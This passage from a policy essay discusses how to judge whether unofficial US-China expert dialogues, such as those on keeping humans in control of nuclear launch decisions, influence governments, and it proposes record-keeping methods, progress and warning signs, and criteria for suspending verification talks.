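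The commitment was not new for the United States, which had promised in 2022, along with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of such decisions. It is unclear why Beijing joined in 2024. Chinese experts may have recommended it after talking with Americans. But Chinese officials could also have heard the proposal from American officials, or decided that they would give up nothing by agreeing because they had never intended to let a machine launch a missile.

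The official talks in Geneva that May also give some reason for doubt. Hass calls them "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. If the unofficial dialogue had been closely connected to official preparations, its members might have prevented this, though perhaps they warned their governments and nobody listened.

The dialogue may have made the idea more familiar, but no public evidence shows that it changed the outcome. It is easier to see how the presidents influenced the experts, by giving them a new topic. Sun now wants the two countries to consider extending the principle beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and suggests that unofficial talks begin by defining which ones.

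To judge more reliably whether a dialogue has worked, historians would need a dated proposal from the dialogue, evidence that an official used the proposal, and some indication of what that official had planned before. A verification group can start collecting such evidence at its first meeting.

### Keeping a record from the start

Before the first session, each member could privately write down how well they expect each verification method to work and what would change their mind. A similar group of experts who will not attend could answer the same questions. Both groups would answer again a year later.

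Suppose four of the twelve members think at the start that network taps could support a treaty, and eight think so after a year. Among twelve outsiders, the number rises from four to six, perhaps because members and outsiders read the same new papers. The dialogue might then account for two of the four changes among its members. A difference of two people is too small to prove that the dialogue had an effect, but with this comparison a sponsor could not credit it with all four changes.

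Governments could do something similar. Each ministry could write down its current position on inspections, keep the document secret, and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. Nobody could then rewrite the document later to make the dialogue look more or less important. Ministries may well refuse, but even an ordinary dated memo would be better evidence than a participant's memory twenty years later.

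The signs below assume a group working under the specimen mandate.

| Time | Signs of progress | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| One year | The group has delivered its report, and officials in both capitals are preparing replies. Members on each side have dropped a technical claim after seeing the data. | Members only repeat official positions. One side withholds test data it promised to share. |
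| Three years | Officials have used the group's definitions, error rates or test design in a budget, an instruction or a draft text. An outside laboratory has repeated a trial. | Ministers praise the talks in speeches but have assigned no staff or money to the findings. |
| Ten years | An agreement uses the method, or trained teams in both countries could put an up-to-date version to work within months. | The method works only on obsolete chips, or only its inventors can operate it. |

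The ten-year test does not require a treaty, because the Group of Scientific Experts would then have failed it. Ten years after the group's creation, test-ban negotiations were still eight years away, but the group had already run its first worldwide trial, so a sponsor could have seen that it was making progress. A sponsor would have judged the Pugwash plan for sealed stations more favorably after three months, when Khrushchev took it up, than after three years.

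### When to change or close the channel

Most warning signs are reasons to repair the dialogue. If members defend their governments' positions, the conveners can replace some of those members or choose a question further from current negotiations. If no official reads the reports, the group should send them to someone else, preferably someone who has a decision to make. If one side withholds data, the other should stop supplying the same kind of data until the exchange is equal again.

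A sponsor should suspend the meetings if a government threatens members with prosecution for permitted work, or demands an unrelated concession as a condition of continuing. It should end the joint trials if a delegation knowingly submits false measurements, because neither government could then rely on the results. It should also end them if a government repeatedly uses the unfinished study as an excuse to postpone a decision that does not depend on it. The sponsor should not stop the meetings or trials because of an honest disagreement about data or a year without a breakthrough.

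Some contact can continue after the trials end. When Pugwash began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy, and the Americans took about seven years to win over the head of the Soviet delegation. Keeping two co-chairs talking every few months would cost almost nothing, and they could bring a group back together much faster than strangers could.
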